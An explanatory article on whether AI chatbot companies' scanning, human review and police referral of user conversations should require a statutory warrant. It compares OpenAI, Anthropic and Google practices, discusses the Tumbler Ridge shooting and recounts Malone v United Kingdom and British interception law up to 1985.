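# Should AI companies' monitoring of user conversations require a statutory warrant? The lesson of Malone v United Kingdom

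## How do AI companies monitor conversations, and when do they tell the police?

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan conversations for signs of misuse. Staff and contractors read some of the conversations it flags, and the companies pass a few to the police. They do nearly all of this under rules that they wrote themselves and can change. Should a statute require them to have a warrant first? A warrant is a written authorisation, issued by a minister or a judge on stated grounds, for an intrusion that would otherwise be unlawful or unregulated.

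Britain had a similar argument about the telephone. In 1984, in *Malone v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that British law lacked clear enough rules for telephone tapping and for the Post Office's practice of voluntarily giving the police records of calls. Parliament responded to the ruling in 1985 with a system of warrants. The Court hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that protects private life and correspondence, among other things. The Convention binds states and their public authorities, which are bodies that do the state's work, such as police forces and ministries. Much of the legal difficulty arises because OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is not a public authority in any ordinary sense.

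If a man in Leeds spent several evenings telling ChatGPT how much he hated a former colleague, and then started asking about the colleague's daily routine, his conversation could pass through four stages. In scanning, software checks for signs of misuse before any person reads the conversation. In human review, the company's staff or contractors read what the software has flagged. In voluntary referral, the company decides to send a user's data to the police without an order to do so. In compelled disclosure, it hands over data because a warrant, court order or other binding demand requires it.

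### The company is the other party to the chat

When two people spoke by telephone in 1984, the telephone company carried the call without needing to know what they said, and anyone who listened in was a third party. The man in Leeds is writing to OpenAI's own system, rather than through it to another person, and the system has to process his words to answer them.

The privacy policy of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, defines a user's "Inputs" as the content the user submits to its services. The policy is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares old and new versions of company policies. Interception roughly means making the content of a communication available to someone other than its sender or intended recipient, though the exact definition varies by statute. If the company is the intended recipient, its scanning looks more like a shop opening its own mail than like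 a wiretap.

That comparison has limits. Chatbots now reach into other services, which brings in other people's messages. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when a user asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise an email from a named contact, Google processes personal data about that contact, who never wrote to Gemini. Google also asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. It would have no reason to give this warning if nobody were inclined to treat the chat as private.

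### Scanning

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists the company's tools as classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and unspecified "other monitoring systems". A classifier is a program trained to sort text or images into categories, such as threatening and harmless. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, which makes them better suited to conversations whose meaning depends on context. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal, mostly images of child abuse, and involves no judgement about meaning. Blocklists are lists of barred items, such as words or web addresses.

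The man's first message might not trigger any of these. OpenAI observed that a message can seem harmless alone but more worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several, and its systems analyse users' behaviour as well as their words. No person makes a decision about him at this point. OpenAI decided beforehand what to look for, and the written standard is its Usage Policies, under which it may prohibit the use of its tools for threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, destruction of property and "illicit activity", a phrase that could cover a great deal. OpenAI did not mention notifying the user when the software flags him, and at this stage he has no decision to appeal.

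Ordinary users cannot opt out of this monitoring. Users who turn off Gemini's Keep Activity setting stop Google from using their future chats to improve its AI models, unless they send feedback. Google still uses those chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. The same goes for Gemini's "temporary" chats. Anthropic lets users refuse to have their conversations used for training, except those it has flagged for safety review, according to the policy text on ConductAtlas. The exception therefore applies whether or not a person ever agrees with the flag.

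Some business customers had "zero data retention" contracts, under which Anthropic kept no copy of what they sent or received. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, and now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers those models (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Its reason was that classifiers can detect some kinds of misuse only by examining many requests together. That reason is plausible and would be stronger for each more capable model, so the amount of conversation that companies store for safety purposes will probably grow.

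### Human review

Once the software has flagged the man in Leeds, trained reviewers at OpenAI look at the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in his behaviour over time. OpenAI uses reviewers because, as it conceded, automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance; he might, for example, be writing a novel. The reviewers can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a breach of policy, or escalate the case for closer study. They again apply the Usage Policies, and also consider whether the user may carry out an act of violence.

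If OpenAI finds a serious enough breach, it closes the user's account and tries to find and ban any others they have. The user will notice the closure and can appeal. OpenAI hears the appeal itself, and the statement does not provide for review by an outside body.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that ratio is not a reliable measure of how often the monitoring is wrong. The number of bans is also a poor guide to how much dangerous use there is, because it includes bans for breaching the commercial terms or the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, as well as for abuse of the kind the man in Leeds might be suspected of.

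Google's reviewers rate Gemini's answers so that the company can improve them, and they also look for violations of its terms of service. Some reviewers work for outside contractors, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms. This protects the user from curious contractors, but he can't tell from it who inside Google can still connect the chat to his name.

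Of the published controls on who may read a conversation, Anthropic's are the tightest, but they cover only business customers that had to give up zero retention. By default, no employee can read these customers' stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one by a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. These assurances do not extend to free or paid personal accounts, the sort the man in Leeds would have.

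The companies also differ in how long they keep what they have flagged or read. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for personal accounts. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. If the automated systems have flagged the chat as violating the Usage Policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores its software assigned for up to seven. The company can therefore keep a score marking a conversation as a probable violation for as long as five years after deleting the text needed to check it.

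Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It deletes unreviewed chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. It keeps temporary chats, and chats held with Keep Activity off, for 72 hours. Both companies reserve the right to keep some data longer, for reasons such as meeting legal obligations and preventing abuse.

### Voluntary referral

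If the reviewer thinks the man in Leeds might really hurt his former colleague, OpenAI escalates the case for a more thorough investigation, in which staff rate the risk against "structured criteria" that the statement does not set out. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI said its criteria were flexible because a user may be dangerous without stating a target, a means and a time.

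OpenAI alone decides whether to tell the police, without approval from a judge or official. It did not say how much of a conversation it sends with its report, and it did not promise to tell the user before or afterwards. Silence is reasonable in some cases, because telling a user who is about to attack someone could bring the attack forward. That reason weakens once the danger has passed or the police have found that there was none, but OpenAI did not commit to telling the user then either. Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but a user could contest a ban without ever learning that the police have his messages.

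OpenAI may also contact people other than the police. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, the company may tell the parent about signs of acute distress, sharing only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In April it was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. It generally directs users who are a danger to themselves to crisis services, and its test for referring a case to the police concerns harm to others.

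Anthropic's written rule is looser. Its current privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The text on ConductAtlas allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary for one of several purposes. These include preventing serious harm to any person or to property, dealing with fraud "or other illegal activity", and enforcing the company's own terms. The policy does not require the harm to be imminent. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic presented its changes to the data-sharing passages as added clarity.

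That is partly fair. The January version already let Anthropic disclose data if it determined that this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety, or to government authorities "to assist in investigations", a phrase with hardly any limit. The July text dropped that phrase and added harm to property. It is hard to say whether the power to disclose grew or shrank, but the policy now names law enforcement next to the grounds for sharing.

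Anthropic's privacy policy must also be compared with OpenAI's April statement cautiously, because companies use privacy policies to reserve the right to do anything they might later want to do, while the statement describes what OpenAI does now. Anthropic may in practice refer people only in cases as grave as those OpenAI describes, but its users can't tell from the policy whether it does.

Google's published rule, by contrast, covers emergencies in which a government agency has come to Google. The company may give the agency information if it reasonably believes that it can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and it lists bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings, suicide prevention and missing persons as examples. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* describes an emergency disclosure request as one where an agency asks the company to disclose information voluntarily. Google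 remains legally free to refuse, and the arrangement is close to what the Post Office did with its call records before 1984.

Companies report child sexual abuse through a separate route. When OpenAI finds abuse material or a child in danger, it reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation that runs a reporting system called the CyberTipline. According to OpenAI's child safety figures for early 2025, a report may contain the material and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it on to the police. Anthropic allows itself discretion elsewhere in its policies, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes the company as saying that it "will report" such material to the authorities when it detects it. American federal law requires providers to report apparent abuse material once they know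 about it but does not require them to look for it, so any scanning is the company's choice.

### Compelled disclosure

Now suppose the police in Leeds hear about the man from somebody else and want his chats. OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January, sets out what they must do (OpenAI, 2026). The company's Irish arm serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American arm serves most other users, including those in Britain.

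American investigators need a subpoena, a court order, a search warrant or something equivalent to get data other than content, such as a name, an email address or payment details. A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence that an agency can often issue without asking a judge. To get the content of conversations, investigators need a warrant or its equivalent. OpenAI requires each request to identify the account, the period and the categories of data, and it supplies only what the legal document specifies.

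A foreign police force can send a legal order directly to OpenAI's American company, which may accept it if the order would bind a company in the country that issued it and if disclosure is consistent with American law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise the police must go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments. Irish authorities need an order that a judge has authorised. While investigators prepare their legal request, they can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

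The user is in a much better position when the government demands his data than when the company refers him to the police voluntarily. OpenAI tells him about a demand before it discloses anything, which may give him time to find a lawyer, unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional, for instance because notice could endanger someone. If a gagging order prevents notice, OpenAI tells him when the order expires. Anthropic and Google make similar promises with similar exceptions, and both generally require valid legal process outside emergencies. Google says American authorities can also use a National Security Letter, which needs no judge's approval, but only to get limited subscriber information.

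OpenAI may disclose user data without legal process in an emergency if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The agency requesting the data must explain the danger, why there is no time to obtain an order, and how the data would help. Because the company decides whether to disclose, emergency disclosures are legally voluntary, like voluntary referrals, even though the policy covers them alongside warrants.

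An American detective who wants to force OpenAI to produce the content of the Leeds man's chats already needs a warrant. OpenAI needs no warrant to scan the chats with classifiers, have its reviewers read them or call the police about them, so any argument for a new statutory warrant has to be about these practices.

### The published counts

The latest figures, for January to June 2026, come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The latest available outcomes are for July to December 2025 and come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. The figures in brackets are the number of requests for which the company disclosed data.

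| Government requests | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 620 | 224 (146) | 20 (7) |
| Content | 146 | 75 (62) | 2 (2) |
| Emergency | 28 | 10 (1) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content roughly doubled in six months, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. The numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025 the company gave data in response to one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it does not automatically accept an agency's claim that a life is at stake, although the report gives no reasons for the refusals. The table leaves out American national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

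OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request of any kind that it received. It may file several reports about one user or image, so the number of suspects may be lower. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same period. It attributed 12,614 to hash matching, 2,018 to a classifier that looks for previously uncatalogued images, and 193 to other matters such as grooming, leaving 254 unexplained. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total from all sources at 21.3 million for 2025, so both companies contribute only a small share.

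Even with those allowances, most of the information the authorities receive from OpenAI starts with the company's own scanning. A law that dealt only with police demands would not cover it.

Neither OpenAI's transparency page nor Anthropic's gives the number of users the company has referred to the police on its own initiative for threats of violence. Outsiders can learn how many subpoenas the companies received, but they cannot tell even roughly how many of these referrals OpenAI made last year.

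### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, and then herself. Ten days later the Lethbridge Herald (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had known of her account since the previous summer.

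OpenAI confirmed the main events in a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. The automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. However, they did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI told nobody outside the company. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities but decided that the activity did not meet the higher threshold for a referral.

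The scanning and review therefore worked as designed, at least for that account. OpenAI did not voluntarily refer it to the police because it fell below the threshold the company had set. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the killings. After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave them that as well.

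OpenAI had by then changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago", no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and would refer the same account if it discovered it today. If her dates are right, the looser criteria were probably in place before 10 February, but they seem to have had no effect on a case that reviewers had already closed. Solomon later said that OpenAI would go back through previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, when asked about this, listed other steps and did not specifically confirm it.

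The wording of the test has also changed. Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quoted the standard at the time of the ban as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter referred to planning, which is narrower than risk, since a person can be dangerous without a plan. The April statement refers to risk again, but only of "harm", without saying that it must be serious or physical. Some of this may be loose drafting. Still, users could not have worked out in advance from these three versions what would get them reported to the police, and OpenAI could, without consulting anyone, change whether the same facts led to a report.

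*Malone* arose because the police had obtained too much with too little legal basis, whereas after Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers were angry that the police had obtained nothing. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that the government would regulate if OpenAI did not make changes. A warrant requirement would not have helped, because it would have added a step between the reviewers and the police. If a legislature had set a public rule before June 2025 on when to refer cases to the police, OpenAI might have decided differently, but that depends on what was in the chats, which OpenAI has not published.

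The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker than O'Leary's letter. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had raised concerns about the account at the time, which O'Leary did not address. Claims in the lawsuits against OpenAI about what it knew and should have done remain allegations until a court rules on them. British Columbia is among those suing, as *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported in September. OpenAI accepts that it did not alert the police before the killings, but has not accepted that it was legally obliged to.

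## What did the European Court of Human Rights decide in Malone?

James Malone was an antique dealer in Dorking, Surrey. In March 1977 the police charged him with handling stolen goods. The jury at his first trial, in the summer of 1978, acquitted him on some charges and could not agree on the others. A second jury could not agree either, and the prosecution then dropped the case. During the first trial, it emerged that the notebook of the officer in charge contained details of one of Malone's telephone conversations. The prosecution's barrister accepted that the police had obtained these details by interception, under a warrant from the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police.

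Malone suspected much more interception. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), he had heard unusual noises on his line, and his letters had arrived unsealed or sealed with identical tape. He said the police had searched the premises of about twenty people he had recently telephoned. He asked the police and the Post Office, which then ran the telephones as well as the mail, to remove any listening devices, and both replied that they had no authority in the matter. The government admitted only the one interception. It refused to say whether it had tapped Malone's own line or intercepted any of his other calls, arguing that an answer might expose informers, but it denied that the police had obtained a list of the numbers he dialled.

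### Warrants without a statute

No Act of Parliament had created the warrant that the Home Secretary signed. Until 1937 the Post Office held that anyone who ran a telephone service could lawfully listen in on calls. Police who wanted to hear a suspect's calls arranged it directly with the Post Office's Director-General, without a minister's signature. An AI company might describe its position today similarly, except that the Post Office was then a government department.

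In 1937 the Home Secretary and the minister in charge of the Post Office decided that Post Office staff should no longer record conversations for the police without a warrant from the Home Secretary. They copied the requirement from the mail, where a proclamation of 1663 had already forbidden anyone to open letters without a Secretary of State's warrant. They made the change as policy and did not ask Parliament to legislate.

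Twenty years later a committee of Privy Councillors, senior advisers to the Crown, tried to find out where the power to intercept communications came from. Some lawyers told the committee, chaired by the judge Lord Birkett, that the power belonged to the royal prerogative. Others said it was a common law power to protect the realm, or that it had grown out of the Crown's monopoly on carrying letters. The committee called the origin obscure and did not choose between these explanations. It observed that successive Acts of Parliament had recognised the opening of letters, and found it hard to see why a power over letters and telegrams should not extend to telephone calls. It added that Parliament could amend the law if anyone thought this too uncertain.

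The committee described the Home Secretary's discretion as "absolute". It had been appointed because, in 1956, the Home Secretary let the barristers' professional body see transcripts of a gangster's calls for its investigation of a barrister who dealt with him. The committee thought this a mistake, but accepted that the Home Secretary had acted within his powers.

In practice the Home Office limited police warrants under conditions it first set out in a 1951 letter to the Metropolitan Police. The offence had to be really serious, ordinary methods of investigation had to have failed or be unlikely to work, and there had to be good reason to expect the interception would produce a conviction. "Serious" meant mainly that a first offender could expect three years in prison. The government counted handling stolen goods as serious because it believed much organised crime depended on receivers.

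The committee also considered having magistrates or High Court judges issue the warrants, but decided against it. It reasoned that if many people could sign them, control would be looser and the police might get warrants more easily. It preferred to tighten the existing system. Before 1957 a warrant lasted until somebody cancelled it, but afterwards it expired within two months unless the Home Secretary renewed it, for no more than a month at a time.

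By Malone's time, a senior police officer applied for a warrant in writing, the top civil servant at the Home Office checked the application, and the Home Secretary decided whether to grant it. Each telephone warrant named one line. Post Office staff recorded the calls, listening only to check the equipment, and a special police unit transcribed the relevant parts. The Post Office staff then wiped the tape, usually within a week. Nobody told the person concerned, even after the investigation had ended. Since the police did not use intercepted calls as evidence in court, Malone would probably never have had proof of the interception without the notebook.

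According to Statewatch's *Telephone tapping figures 1937-1990* (1991), the Home Secretary issued between 377 and 468 telephone warrants a year for England and Wales from 1969 to 1979. The figure for 1979 was 411, when the country had about 26 million telephones. These numbers are low, but they understate how many people the police overheard, because tapping one line also picked up everyone who called it. Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, shows that when an MP asked how the 411 warrants were divided between the police, customs and the Security Service, the Home Secretary replied that he had nothing to add.

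### Megarry's ruling

In October 1978 Malone sued the head of the Metropolitan Police in the High Court. He argued that neither statute nor common law gave anyone the power to tap telephones, so tapping was unlawful even with a warrant. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, dismissed the claim in February 1979.

Megarry began by asking what law the tapping had broken. The police need legal authority to search a house because entering it without permission is a trespass. The Post Office had not trespassed, because it had made its recordings on its own premises, from wires in its own network. Nobody owned the words that passed along a telephone line. English law contained no general right of privacy and no specific right to hold a private telephone conversation at home, and the Post Office owed its customers no duty of confidence. Megarry concluded that tapping was lawful "simply because there is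 nothing to make it unlawful", and so needed no authorisation.

On this reasoning, the police had not needed the Home Secretary's warrant to make the tapping lawful. The court had more or less endorsed the Post Office's view from before 1937. Megarry limited his decision to cases like this one, in which the Post Office tapped a line on its own premises, under a warrant, to help the police deal with crime. He said he was deciding nothing about tapping by other people or for other purposes.

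Malone had also relied on the European Convention on Human Rights. Megarry could not enforce it, because it was not then part of English law, but he compared English practice with the West German surveillance system that the European Court had examined in *Klass* the year before. He found that English law contained none of the German safeguards. Home Office procedure included counterparts to a few of them, but ministers could change it at any time without telling anyone. He found it "impossible to see" how English law could satisfy the Convention.

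The judge did not develop the law himself because a proper system would need new offices with defined functions and detailed rules about who could tap whom. Judges are badly placed to invent these. In *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* he called telephone tapping "a subject which cries out for legislation". He added that suspects need safeguards more than other people do, because even a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be unfounded.

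### The government's refusal

The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, gave the government's answer on 1 April 1980. He told the Commons that Megarry had found tapping under warrant to be legal and that no legislation was needed to make it so (Hansard, 1980). He argued that interception worked only if it was secret, so Parliament could not control it in the normal way and the public had to trust ministers to strike the right balance. He said a statute would let the courts inquire into how the power was used, at the very least with the complainant present, which would make interception less useful to investigators. He also thought that the existing safeguards would protect people no better if Parliament enacted them.

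Whitelaw's argument from secrecy justified less than he wanted. He had just published the conditions for issuing warrants in a government White Paper, so a statute that repeated them would have revealed nothing new. Tony Benn, a former Labour minister, asked for legislation on the principles of interception and expressly excluded operational details. Another Labour MP, Alexander Lyon, pointed out that magistrates could already issue warrants to search the premises of terrorists, and that most Convention countries had legislated on tapping. Whitelaw replied that English law was different. His worry about the courts was more serious, because a judge who heard a complaint might have to tell a suspect that he was under surveillance, but Parliament could have limited what a court could disclose.

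Instead of a statute, Whitelaw offered the White Paper and a continuous check by a senior judge. The Prime Minister appointed Lord Diplock, a judge in the country's highest court, who could see all the relevant papers and reported to her. Paul Scott (2023) places him at the forefront of the now familiar practice of having senior judges audit the use of surveillance powers rather than decide individual disputes. The post had no basis in statute, and its terms of reference did not mention hearing complaints.

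Diplock examined a random selection of apparently typical cases. He found that the police and the other agencies had stated the facts accurately in their applications and had sought warrants only in proper cases. According to Hansard (1981), Whitelaw welcomed the report and changed nothing, while Bob Cryer, a Labour MP, called it so complacent that it amounted to a whitewash. That seems harsh, given what Diplock had checked, but outsiders could not test his conclusions. His later reports stayed secret apart from their general findings.

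In January 1981 the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure also recommended a statute. It had no evidence that the existing controls were failing, but thought statutory rules would be clearer and open to public scrutiny. A few months later the government defeated attempts in Parliament to make it an offence to intercept calls without a warrant. In April 1982 Whitelaw announced that "serious crime" would now include some offences that might not bring a first offender three years in prison but offered the prospect of very large profits. Diplock had recommended the change (Hansard, 1982). It took effect without legislation, which later caused the government's lawyers some difficulty in Strasbourg.

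### The test under Article 8

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime. The Court therefore asks, in order, whether there was an interference, whether it was in accordance with the law, and whether it was necessary.

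The Court readily found an interference with Malone's rights. Telephone conversations count as both private life and correspondence, and the government had admitted intercepting one of his. The Court also held that a system of secret surveillance interferes with the rights of anyone it may be used against, even if they cannot show that it has been used on them. The government had conceded that Malone, as a suspected receiver of stolen goods, was the sort of person whose calls the police might intercept. He could therefore challenge the whole system, and the Court did not have to decide whether the strange noises and resealed envelopes were signs of further surveillance.

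The phrase "in accordance with the law" sounds as if it asks only whether the police obeyed national law. The Court had already read more into it in earlier cases, about a newspaper and about prisoners' letters, and in *Malone* it set out these requirements:

1. The interference must have some basis in national law, which may be unwritten.
2. People must be able to find out which legal rules apply.
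3. The rules must be precise enough for a person to foresee, to a reasonable degree and with advice if necessary, what may follow from a given action.
4. The law must give some protection against arbitrary interference by public authorities.

The government objected that the second and third requirements made sense only for laws that people have to obey. It argued that a law about tapping, unlike rules on what a prisoner may write in a letter, does not require the suspect to do anything. The Court agreed that people have no right to know when the police are likely to listen, since they could then change their behaviour. But it held that the law must be clear enough to show people in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may use the power.

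The Court insisted on this because the surveillance was secret, which Whitelaw had given as a reason for not legislating. Neither the person concerned nor the public can scrutinise secret surveillance, so there is an obvious risk that officials will use it arbitrarily. Giving them unlimited discretion would be contrary to the rule of law. The law itself had to set out the scope of their discretion and how they were to exercise it, although Parliament did not have to put every procedural detail into a statute.

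### Why British tapping failed

In *Malone*, the Court decided that English law did not indicate clearly enough the scope of the power to intercept communications and the manner of its use. Leon Brittan, the Home Secretary by the time of the ruling, accurately summarised it this way in Hansard (1984). Both sides accepted that interception under the Home Secretary's warrant was lawful in England and Wales, and the Court proceeded on that basis. It also acknowledged that the government had published detailed procedures, which had kept the number of warrants fairly low.

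It was hard to tell which of the published rules were law. The main provision, section 80 of the Post Office Act 1969, let ministers go on requiring the Post Office to pass on communications "for the like purposes and in the like manner" as before Parliament turned it from a government department into a public corporation. The government's lawyers argued that these words had fixed the practice of 1968 in law. On their reading, the Home Secretary had to sign each warrant personally, and each warrant had to be for the detection of crime, name a line and have a time limit. Only a new Act could change these requirements.

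The Court relied on several reasons for doubt raised by the European Commission of Human Rights, which considered complaints before they reached the Court. Section 80 referred to what ministers "may" require. That could mean anything they could lawfully have required in 1968, when there were no clear legal limits, rather than what they had actually done. Even if the section did fix the old practice, nobody could say which parts of it. Ministers had widened the definition of serious crime twice since 1969 without going to Parliament. Megarry had regarded the arrangements as merely administrative. The White Paper had not mentioned section 80 as governing warrants. Whitelaw had told the Commons that the arrangements should stay out of legislation, yet four years later the government argued that most of them had been in legislation all along.

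It was unclear whether the law required a warrant. Section 80 did not itself make it unlawful to intercept a call without one. The Commission thought it did so when read with older offences that punished Post Office staff for disclosing messages, but Malone disagreed and cited Megarry. He also pointed to a 1977 Home Office circular on how the Post Office could supply information to the police. The relevant part did not mention warrants. It told officers that in urgent cases of serious crime, the Post Office might authorise them to see a telegram after a telephone call from a senior officer. In May 1984, three months after the hearing in Strasbourg, the Home Office withdrew most of the passage on telegrams as "in some respects misleading".

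All eighteen judges found a breach of Article 8 because English law on the power to intercept communications was "somewhat obscure and open to differing interpretations". Nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of the power rested on legal rules and which on the government's discretion. The judges did not decide which reading of the law was correct, because that was a matter for the English courts.

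A policy can therefore be public, sensible and faithfully followed, as this one mostly seems to have been, and still fail the test if the officials who apply it are free to rewrite it. The extension of "serious crime" in 1982 may well have been reasonable, but it was made without a vote in Parliament, and a citizen who had read the White Paper in 1980 would have been wrong about the rules two years later.

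### Metering

Malone had complained separately about metering, in which the telephone company records the numbers dialled and the time and length of calls, but not their content. The Post Office did this with a device called a meter check printer, which used only signals that its network already received. The Post Office had designed metering for its own purposes, such as charging customers correctly, investigating complaints about poor service and checking for abuse of the system.

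The state did not require the Post Office to keep these records. If they existed, a court could subpoena them, as it could a bank's records, but the police had no other way to compel the Post Office to hand them over. The police did not usually need one, because the Post Office sometimes supplied records when they asked, and might start metering a line to produce them.

Merlyn Rees, then the Labour Home Secretary, told Parliament in February 1978 that the information had to be vital to inquiries into a serious crime and unobtainable from other sources (Hansard, 1978). The Court repeated this condition. But Rees had also said that the Post Office might help the police investigate people who cheated the Post Office of payment, or offences such as indecent or menacing calls, and he did not say that those had to be serious. The announced practice was therefore somewhat wider than the judgment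 suggests.

The Post Office applied these conditions as its own policy. Hansard's *Telephone calls* (1978) records that the day after Rees's answer, the industry minister Gerald Kaufman declined to order the Post Office to stop giving the police details of calls, on the ground that it did so only in exceptional circumstances. Les Huckfield, another industry minister, refused a similar request about the original printed record. He understood that the Post Office would release the original only to a court that required it, according to Hansard's *Telephones meter check tape recordings*.

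In Strasbourg the government argued that metering did not engage Article 8, because nobody listened to the calls. The Court accepted that a telephone company may legitimately collect such information for billing or to investigate complaints, unlike interception, which is illegitimate unless the state can justify it. However, it held that the numbers a person dials are an "integral element" of his calls, so the Post Office interfered with a subscriber's rights if it released them to the police without his consent. The Court did not criticise the Post Office for keeping records for its own purposes.

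Malone had no proof that anyone had metered his line for the police, and the government denied that anyone had. The Court still let him complain about the practice itself, as it had with interception, because he was a suspected receiver of stolen goods and so presumably among the people the practice might affect.

The release of call records failed the "in accordance with the law" test more plainly than tapping had. The government could at least argue that section 80, an obscure statutory provision, covered tapping, but ministers had never used it to demand metering records. The practice was lawful in England because no rule forbade the Post Office to comply voluntarily with a police request, and ministers had told Parliament about the conditions for release. But the Court could find no legal rules on the scope of the authorities' discretion or how they should exercise it, beyond "the simple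 absence of prohibition". Megarry had held that tapping needed no authority because nothing made it unlawful. The Court held that the absence of a prohibition was not enough for the release of call records to satisfy the Convention.

The Commission had voted seven to three, with two abstentions, that it was unnecessary to decide the point about metering, but the Court decided it. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti wrote in a separate opinion that records without content deserved protection because officials can deduce things from them that they have no business knowing, and because apparently neutral data may be as revealing as sensitive data.

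Two features of the ruling matter for companies that report their users today. The Court wrote of the discretion of "public authorities" without separating the Post Office's decision to release the records from the police's decision to ask for them. The Post Office was a public corporation under some ministerial control, so the judges did not need to consider what would follow if a private company had held the records. The practice before them also began with a police request, and they did not consider a telephone company that noticed something suspicious in its own records and went to the police unprompted.

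### What the Court left undecided

Because the Court found that the interferences were not in accordance with the law, it did not decide whether they were necessary in a democratic society. It accepted that the police may need a power to intercept calls to fight serious crime, but said that any such system must contain adequate guarantees against abuse. It did not say whether the Home Secretary's personal scrutiny, the time limits and Diplock's review were adequate guarantees. It left the same question open for metering.

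Malone had also argued that he had no effective remedy in Britain, contrary to Article 13 of the Convention. The Commission had agreed with him by ten votes to one. The government replied that anyone whose calls the Post Office had intercepted without a warrant could go to the police or the courts, and that anyone who thought a warrant unjustified could complain to the Home Secretary, who would cancel it if the complaint was sound. It added that no complaint to the police or the Home Secretary had ever proved well founded. One would expect this if the system worked perfectly, but also if people never found out that their calls had been intercepted. The Court held by sixteen votes to two that it did not need to decide the point. The two dissenters, Franz Matscher and João Pinheiro Farinha, thought the Court should have found a breach, and complained that the majority had departed from a very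 similar recent case without giving a reason.

The judgment left compensation undecided, and the parties settled the question in 1985. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Malone v. the United Kingdom (Article 50)* (1985), the government repaid Malone's legal costs and returned money that the police had seized at his arrest and later kept towards the costs he owed them. He had asked for a moderate sum for the interception itself, but the settlement did not list one.

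The Court also did not hold that a warrant is the only lawful form of control. Because the government had presented the warrant as its main safeguard, the Court examined whether English law required one. It asked whether legal rules limited the authorities' discretion clearly enough, which a statute might do without requiring warrants. It condemned the release of metering records because there were no such rules, and did not say that a minister or judge should have approved each request.

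Pettiti went much further, arguing that a system without judicial control could violate Article 8 even if a detailed statute governed it. He noted that most member states of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, had legislated on interception and usually placed it under the control of a judge. None of the other seventeen judges joined his opinion, and when Parliament legislated in 1985, it left the power to issue warrants with ministers.

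## What did the Interception of Communications Act 1985 set up, and did it work?

Less than a year after the judgment in *Malone*, Parliament legislated on interception, which Whitelaw had refused to do in 1980. The *Interception of Communications Act 1985* became law in July 1985 and took effect on 10 April 1986. In a February 1985 White Paper, the government had promised a clear statutory framework that would command public confidence, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997).

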